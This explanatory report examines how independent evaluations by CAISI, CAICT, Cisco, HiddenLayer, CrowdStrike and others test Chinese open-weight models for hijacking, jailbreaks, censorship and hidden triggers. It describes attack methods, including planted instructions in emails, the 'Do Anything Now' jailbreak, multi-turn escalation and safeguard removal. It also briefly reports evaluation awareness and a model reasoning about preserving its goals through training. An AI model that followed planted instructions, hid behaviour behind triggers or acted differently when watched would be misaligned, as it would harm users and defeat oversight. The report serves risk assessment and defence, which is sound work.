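# Independent evaluations of foreign open-weight AI models as evidence for trusting them

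## What does it mean to trust weights whose training nobody outside saw?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). People outside China use them widely. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), puts Chinese developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March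 2026.

A company that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to the publisher, the organisation that trained the model and released its weights. The publisher cannot read the company's prompts or change the model after the download. That settles one common worry about foreign AI, but whatever the training put into the weights is still there. Nobody outside the publisher watched that training, so the company has to judge it by testing the finished model. Government institutes, security companies and researchers have been running such tests since early 2025.

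### What the weights are, and why nobody can simply read them

A language model is a neural network: many layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's depend on the user's text, which software has turned into numbers, while the w's stay fixed. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

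No engineer chooses the w's. They start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them. The program feeds in a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the token that really follows, and computes an error, L. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w measures how much the error changes when that one weight changes, and η is a small step size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers repeat this update over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Both stages change the same weights, and the finished file doesn't record which example changed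 which weight.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the exact probabilities it assigns after any given input. But nobody knows how to go through the weights and list the inputs that lead to bad outputs. This is partly because there are so many weights (Kimi K2 has a trillion), but mostly because a single weight in a trained network usually has no meaning of its own.

Experiments on tiny networks from November 2026 show that weights can be perfectly legible when somebody designed them, but that trained weights are harder to interpret. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London examined a network that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had written directly, number by number, to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two AI models translated it into Python code,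 and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tried. A network of the same shape that learned the game through ordinary training uses nearly all of its weights. When the team trained networks on three new games, Astra could recover where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a strong AI model, every weight of some small image-recognition networks, about 125,000 numbers each. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it traced the calculation in between. It mistook a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on pictures of animals. Kimi K2 is about eight million times larger than those networks. Researchers have also trained language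 models specifically to read weights, but the experiments in *Weight Oracles* (2026) use networks of roughly 2,000 weights, and the method becomes impractical beyond a few million. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a late-2025 review of research into what networks compute internally, describes that research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

Looking for signs that something is wrong is easier than reading the weights in full, and may well work where reading fails. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could often identify a small language model that somebody had tampered with, though it never worked out what the tampering did.

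### What the publisher hands over

Meinhardt and colleagues compared four Chinese model families from 2025: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each publisher released the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the layers connect) and code, with a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute the model. Kimi K2's licence has one condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue credit the model. Each publisher also released a technical report between two days and two and a half weeks after launch, and DeepSeek later added a peer-reviewed version with a 12-page safety report. Publishers measure the benchmark scores in such reports themselves. These companies have since moved on to newer models, such as Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek-V4.

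Publishers usually withhold the training data and code, the intermediate versions saved during training, and the training logs. Many people argue that a model released without its data and code should not be called "open source", and Luong notes that most models described as open are open only in their weights. Without the withheld material, outsiders cannot search the data for planted examples or find when in training an odd behaviour first appeared, and they have only the finished model and the publisher's account of how it was made.

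American models raise the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. The leading American companies mostly do not release their weights, and a customer who pays for a closed American model is also trusting training they never saw. For a ministry in Berlin or a bank in New York, the difference is mostly who the publisher answers to and what the customer could do if something turned out to be wrong.

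### An authentic file can still be a bad one

Software distributors have long used checksums to let people verify that a file is genuine. A checksum, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight in a trillion produces a different string. To sign a model, the publisher computes hashes for all of its files, lists them in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. The downloader recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing-tools project Sigstore, describes how signing can happen inside the training workflow, with an entry in a transparency log, so that a rogue insider cannot pass off a new model as the company's.

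All of this establishes only who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, sorts the claims a publisher can sign into three groups in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). An integrity claim ties a model to its hash. A provenance claim ties it to a process and that process's inputs. Property claims cover everything else, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature ties A to the claim and exposes any later edit, but whether the claim is true still depends on A. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data. Google (2023) promoted signatures for models but conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model.

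A signature protects users against somebody else swapping a model file on its way to them. If the publisher itself had sabotaged the model, it would sign the file as usual and the signature would still verify. A 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, lists the two dangers separately, as an attacker replacing a good model with a malicious one and a model being trained on poisoned data.

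The protection also ends once someone modifies the model, which happens routinely. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 or Meta's Llama 3, so each of them contains two companies' training. CoSAI proposes that whoever makes a modified version sign it again, since the original signature no longer matches. The user then has to trust that signer as well as the original publisher.

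### Backdoors, jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or date. According to the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the backdoor.

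A hypothetical coding assistant normally writes pages that look up customers by name so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as plain text. But when a project's files mention one particular payments company, the assistant pastes the visitor's text straight into the database command. A stranger can then type a command in place of a name and read the whole customer table. The company's name is the trigger. Programmers at other firms see only good code, and those affected may put the flaw down to an ordinary mistake, since models also write insecure code by accident.

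The word "deliberately" in the definition is hard to apply, because a model's outputs can't show what anyone intended. Training can link a behaviour to an odd feature of the input by accident. A backdoor may also have been planted by someone other than the publisher. Developers collect training text from all over the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy web addresses on a published list of training sources and replace their content. An honest publisher can therefore unknowingly release a model with a backdoor.

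A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. In agent hijacking, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker. (An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as an email account or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks.) The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally receive the developer's trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, so an agent can mistake text in an email for instructions it should follow.

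### Four questions for a tester

An evaluation of a foreign open-weight model might set out to answer any of these:

1. How capable is the model?
2. How well does it resist attack by others, through jailbreaks or hijacking?
3. How does it behave on ordinary inputs?
4. Does it hide behaviour that ordinary inputs do not bring out?

How much each question matters depends on what the model is used for. A hijacking or a hidden trigger could do only modest harm in a model that summarises public documents for a person to read, but a lot in an agent that can change a bank's software. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing the system around them to limit the damage from a bad output, which makes the last question less important but doesn't answer it.

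A good answer to one question about a model does not settle the others. High capability scores, for example, don't show that a model writes secure code, because a coding benchmark typically measures whether a program passes its tests, and a program with a security vulnerability can pass all of them. High scores are not evidence against sabotage either. A publisher that had planted a backdoor would want them, since the backdoor is only useful if people adopt the model. Capability does matter somewhat to the other questions, because a weak model limits what an attacker or a saboteur can achieve through it.

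A model that gives in to simple jailbreaks probably had little or poor safety training. That is a real defect and a good reason to keep the model away from some jobs, but it is hardly a sign that the publisher planted anything. Strong resistance to attack doesn't rule out a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in which a secret word or phrase works as a universal jailbreak. A model with one of these could refuse every attack a tester thinks of and still obey anyone who knows the secret. The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wanted. It covers only the attacks the testers tried, and outsiders without the secret have no particular reason to try the right one.

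Tests on ordinary inputs come closest to measuring what most users want to know, which is whether the model gives accurate answers, writes decent code and slants what it says about politics. They can also catch a clumsy backdoor whose trigger is too common. A careful backdoor is much harder to catch because its trigger can be a single five-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ of those, far too many to test. A tester has to guess what kind of trigger an attacker would have chosen or look for the backdoor in the weights. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

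Testing a model may also change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the trigger for its bad behavior is any prompt that doesn't look like one. Such prompts are common in real use, but a tester will have trouble reproducing them.

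## Which governments and institutes have tested these models, and for what?

The US government tests Chinese models through CAISI, an office of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's press release for the first such evaluation. By late 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the US government now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What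 AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The evaluations of Chinese models below all use the name CAISI.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the office's duties, which are to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track adoption of foreign ones, and assess adversaries' systems for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The office also works to secure American dominance of international standards.

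So the tester has a stake in the result. Lutnick responded to the first evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates", which is a good reason to look closely at how CAISI set up its comparisons. But some of its later findings don't fit that message. In May 2026, for instance, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Such findings are easier to believe because nobody in the Commerce Department had an obvious reason to want them.

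### What CAISI covered

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI released five publications evaluating seven Chinese models. It worked on the last one with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). "Safeguards" in the table means whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests, whether or not the user tries a jailbreak.

| Model | Published | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks and safeguards | Censorship | Search for hidden triggers |
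|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Jailbreaks | Yes | None reported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Both | No | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Safeguards, in exploit tasks only | No | None reported |

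All five publications cover capability, but only two cover hijacking, and none reports a search for hidden triggers, even though CAISI's mandate includes backdoors. CAISI may have run such a search without publishing the results, since its duties include evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which don't usually publish theirs. But companies outside the government can't rely on unpublished results.

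The DeepSeek V4 Pro row slightly overstates the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as comparison models in its security and safeguard tests, about two months after CAISI measured V4's capability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and a few days before the weights were due to be released. The testers could run only a handful of cyber tests because of how they had to host the model. They measured how well Kimi K3 could break into computer systems, and their only evidence about its safeguards was that it never refused to try.

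### How a hijacking test works

CAISI explained its method in a test of an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Each trial goes like this:

1. The testers fill the simulated office with emails, calendar entries and files, and give the agent tools for handling them.
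2. They give the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising the day's messages.
3. They plant an instruction in something the agent will read while doing that job. An email might tell it to send a login code to a stranger.
4. They let the agent run and check whether it carried out the planted instruction. If it did, the attack succeeded.

Repeating this for many pairs of jobs and planted instructions gives an attack success rate. CAISI added some nastier instructions to AgentDojo's own. One told the agent to download and run a program from an unknown address, another to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and another to email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user had a meeting with.

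The success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. The strongest attack they already had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the same model. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, though they weren't designed for them.

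The number of attempts matters too, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time. CAISI tried five harmful instructions 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would practically always be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵ ≈ 0.9999999993

The average stayed at 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI found big differences between the tasks. The agent often ran the malicious script but rarely completed the mass theft of files. These separate rates are more useful than the average for deciding what an agent may access, since a successful attack can mean anything from one stray email to a ransom demand.

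### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

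The ratio alone doesn't show how large the risk is, since it could describe 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, a news account of the full report, gives one pair of rates. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of the hijacking attempts, and the leading American model sent none. The article also reports that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

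Even so, the gap is too large for noise to explain, and it matters more to the people who run these models than almost anything else in the evaluation. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email can harm the company that installed it.

### GLM-5.2 and the 31 public attacks

By July 2026 the situation had improved, at least for one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had published no hijacking results for it, so CAISI had no developer claim to check. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark that simulates an office much as AgentDojo does. The attacker could hide instructions for any of four malicious tasks in an email, a calendar event or a document, making twelve combinations.

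CAISI collected 31 publicly available attacks. For every model and combination, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and scored it on another. This is sensible because a real attacker would also try several attacks and keep the best, and scoring on fresh scenarios keeps lucky results in the first set from inflating the score. The public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model by writing a candidate, testing it, and trying again. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test was much narrower, with one malicious task, one place to hide the attack and five runs of the search, so it gives only a rough ranking.

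The 0% success rate for public attacks means that an attacker who copies one off the internet will probably fail. It is less reassuring about more determined attackers, because a developer could find the same attacks online and train its model to resist them. There is no evidence that Z.ai did this, though it would be reasonable. In the Claude experiment, where the attacker was more determined, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

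CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates varied widely between models, and more capable models weren't always harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test built only from attacks on less resistant models will make a more resistant one look more secure than it is.

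The result for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also doesn't apply to Chinese models in general. CAISI judged it probably more robust than the other open-weight models in the test, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

### Jailbreaks, and what a model will do without one

In a jailbreak test, testers send a model requests it should refuse, first as written and then wrapped in a jailbreak. A second AI model grades whether the first one complied.

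NIST reports that in the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek models gave detailed answers on phishing, malware and similar topics in 95 to 100% of tests, while the American models did so in 5 to 12%.

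CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 was tougher. CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders ask many hacking questions for legitimate reasons. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reported the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. CAISI also counted the relevant keywords in each answer, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce something useless. The jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The sample is small, and each request accounts for more than three percentage points, but a model like R1-0528 would still have stood out.

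CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. In each task, the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. It then works as an agent for up to 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can on the unpatched version. CAISI counted how many turns passed before the model refused, but it never did.

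The wording of the requests reconciles these results. GLM-5.2 refuses when the user states a criminal purpose but complies when the same sort of work is presented as a technical job. That is a weak barrier, because a criminal can leave out the purpose. It's also hard to do much better, since security staff build exploits to test their own systems and their requests look the same. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits either.

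CAISI ran a similar test with sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. The graders checked whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with all the protections their makers normally switch on, including separate programs that screen messages on some topics. It ran GLM-5.2 alone, because that is how the model would run for anyone who downloads it. The gap in refusals is therefore partly due to the filters around the American models. The comparison is the right one for a company choosing between a closed American service and a model on its own servers, though that company could add its own filter to GLM-5.2. It is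 less useful for judging how well Z.ai trained the model.

Safeguards in an open-weight model are easy to remove, because anyone with the weights can edit them so that the model stops refusing, a technique called abliteration. CAISI didn't test any models altered this way, and it describes its numbers as a lower bound because they only measure misuse through prompting. The jailbreak scores will therefore matter most to companies that offer the model to the public, for example in a customer-service chatbot. They are much less useful to a government worried about criminals, because a competent criminal can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

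### The language of the test

CAISI also measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking by asking it questions and counting what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, so an English-only test would have made the model look fairly open. The share was lower still in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

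Anyone studying a Chinese model would think to test its censorship in Chinese. Safety behaviour could also vary by language, but people may not think to check. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 doesn't break down the hijacking or jailbreak results by language, so a German or Japanese company can't tell from it whether the model is as cautious in the company's language as in others.

### Testers outside the US government

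The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes tests of how safely AI models handle coding. In July 2025 CAICT graded two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from the GLM family. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high.

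CAICT put 11 of the 15 models in its two worst categories. That makes the evaluation look serious, since CAICT's closeness to the Chinese state and work with an industry alliance might have made it lenient. But outsiders can do little with the results, because CAICT anonymised most of those it reported. "High risk" is also CAICT's own category, and nothing links it to CAISI's numbers.

Other Chinese tests found problems that are missing from the American evaluations. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes out before it answers, and 6% of the samples fell into categories they considered sensitive. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. Without the starting rate, it is unclear whether the rate tripled from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

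Researchers at Peking University found that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" sent R1 into reasoning that it could not stop. Strings of random characters could do the same. An attacker could use this to run up somebody's computing bill. The tree prompt also works like a trigger, although it was most likely an accident of training. It reads like an ordinary question from a computer science course, so an evaluator working through a standard list of attacks would have had no reason to include it.

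In October 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety lab, reported that a newer GLM model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If a model behaves in training to keep its goals, even an honest publisher could be mistaken about what the training achieved.

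### How much of this covers Qwen

None of CAISI's five evaluations is about a Qwen model. Qwen3-Next-80B appears in CAISI's chart of censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, but only as a comparison. The hijacking, jailbreak and exploit results that CAISI highlighted all concern models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot AI.

CAICT graded 15 models, nine from the Qwen family and six from DeepSeek or the GLM family. ChinAI reports that 11 of the 15 were medium or high risk, so at least five of the Qwen models must have been. The totals don't show which ones these were or what they did wrong.

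This gap matters because people have derived so many models from Qwen. CAISI has concentrated on whichever Chinese model was the most capable at the time, which makes sense if the aim is to track a rival country's progress. That is less helpful to those who have already built on Qwen, such as Singapore's national AI programme. They would have to run their own hijacking and jailbreak tests, or look for tests by security companies and academic researchers.

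## What did security companies find, and how much do their numbers mean?

Security companies tested Chinese models months before CAISI published anything about them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by the end of that month at least three companies had tested it and issued warnings. Their numbers still come up in arguments about Chinese AI, although DeepSeek has released several newer models since.

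### January 2025: three companies test R1

The most famous number is a 100% attack success rate against R1, reported by researchers at Cisco, the network-equipment company, working with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt and succeeded on all 50. Software checked whether R1 had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

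Cisco ran the same test on American models. OpenAI's o1 gave in 26% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Meta's Llama 3.1 gave in 96% of the time, according to Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test*, which is only two prompts fewer than R1 out of 50. A model with a true rate of 94% would still give in to all 50 prompts about one time in 22, so 50 prompts are too few to distinguish R1 from Llama. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too big to be luck.

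Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have made R1 less safe. The comparison doesn't support this very well. Llama 3.1, which lacks R1's kind of reasoning training, did about as badly, while o1, a reasoning model like R1, did best. A commenter on Cisco's post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek put little work into safety.

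Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance tools, reported in its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, four times more prone than o1 to write insecure code, four times more toxic than GPT-4o and three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* adds that R1 was 3.5 times more likely than o1 or Claude 3 Opus to produce content about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

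Ratios like these depend heavily on the comparison model, and Enkrypt AI changes its comparison model from one line to the next. Two of the most alarming ratios use o1, which was unusually hard to jailbreak. By Cisco's numbers, Llama 3.1 was 3.7 times easier to jailbreak than o1, but few people saw that as a reason to fear Meta.

HiddenLayer, another company that sells security software for AI, also looked at whether the downloaded files themselves could harm the computer that runs them. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSh*t* that DeepSeek published R1's weights as safetensors, a file format with no known way to hide a program inside. But to run the weights, the user also needs Python files from DeepSeek and has to turn on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets those files execute any command they contain.

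People can read a model's code, unlike its weights, and the HiddenLayer team read DeepSeek's and found nothing overtly malicious. Three of the files had the same hashes as files in DeepSeek's earlier V3 release, which supports DeepSeek's statement that R1 uses V3's architecture. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for malicious model files, so it had a commercial reason to find something, which makes the clean result easier to believe. The result only covers the files as they were that day. DeepSeek could change them, and a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models, many from other people.

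The weights did worse: "Do Anything Now", a two-year-old jailbreak that most newer models resist, worked on R1, and so did putting the word "not" in front of a forbidden request. The team also forged R1's private reasoning by typing text between the markers that normally enclose it, and got R1 to state that the sky isn't blue. Martin and colleagues give examples but no success rates, so their study shows that these attacks can work, not how often they do. They advised against using R1 in any live product, even on a company's own machines, until others had tested it more.

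### Longer conversations

Real attackers don't give up after one prompt. In November 2025, a Cisco team tested eight open-weight models with both single prompts and longer conversations (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*). The team sent each model 1,024 single attack prompts from Cisco's private collection. They also used another AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to hold conversations with each one, usually of five to ten turns. The conversations covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies, such as starting with harmless questions and escalating, or splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces.

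| Model | Publisher | Success with one prompt | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
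| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The publisher's country explains little of the difference between models. The French model did worst, and Z.ai's model resisted attacks over a conversation slightly better than Microsoft's. The results are still bad for anyone building on Qwen, since Qwen3-32B was the fifth-weakest of the eight models against single-prompt attacks but the third-weakest in conversation.

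The exact figures are less reliable than the broad pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn that repeating the test might give different results. They also report 499 conversations "across all models". If that is the total, each model had about 62, which gives a margin of error of around 12 percentage points for an attack success rate near 50%. But 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations, so they may have meant 499 for each model, which would reduce the margin to about four points.

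They explain the results by saying that Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrate on capability and leave safety to whoever builds a product on the model. That seems plausible for most of the models in the table. They credit Gemma's low score to Google's safety work, but Gemma 3 1B is also a tiny model, and it may sometimes have failed to give harmful help because it lacked the ability.

Cisco later applied the same approach to 15 closed American models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that attack success rates in conversation ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate to 43.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversation. The prompts differed from those in the open-weight study, so these results can't be used to rank Grok against Qwen, but they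 show that an American publisher and closed weights don't guarantee strong safeguards.

Conley and Chang also say they chose prompts partly because the prompts often worked, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real life. Cisco sells this kind of testing and benefits when every model appears to need protection. It has less reason to make one model look worse than another, so the comparisons within each study are more believable than the headline rates.

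Newer Chinese models vary in how well they resist jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that doesn't sell security software. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, so DeepSeek had trained it to refuse, but their jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, much as jailbreaks had against R1. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused most of CAISI's hacking requests even with a jailbreak.

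### Weak safeguards are different from sabotage

A model that has only been pre-trained will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. It learns to refuse later, when the developer trains it on harmful requests and rewards it for turning them down. If the developer rushes this step, the model will answer nearly everything, even if nobody planted that behavior.

Sabotage means adding a behaviour to a model, and finding it takes a different test from measuring safeguards. A tester measures safeguards by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model answers. To look for implanted behaviour, the tester instead sends pairs of harmless requests that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, and checks whether one answer is worse than the other. Cisco's 100% figure comes only from harmful requests, so it is not evidence for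 or against hidden behaviour.

A jailbreak also endangers different people, namely third parties or the company running the chatbot, while an implanted flaw harms the user, who doesn't know about it. It's hard to see what a saboteur would gain from weak refusals, since they help every criminal equally and attract the kind of attention R1 got in January 2025.

### CrowdStrike's trigger words

CrowdStrike, a large American security company, did compare matched requests. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it tested whether R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. The team ran the full R1 model directly, without DeepSeek's app or paid service, so no outside filter could interfere.

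They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they told R1 who the code was for. The customer might be a hospital, a think tank or CrowdStrike itself, and the team could add a place or a group, such as Taiwan, Tibet, the Uyghurs, the Islamic State or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. None of this had any bearing on the task. There were 121 versions of the introduction, including a plain one, and the team sent every prompt five times because R1's answers vary:

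50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 repeats = 30,250 prompts

Another AI model then scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee checked the model by scoring 85 of the answers by hand, and found that it was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

With the plain introduction, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In one example, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet with secret values written straight into the program. The code wasn't valid, but R1 described it as following PayPal's best practices. Without the Tibetan customer in the prompt, R1 had produced a secure version.

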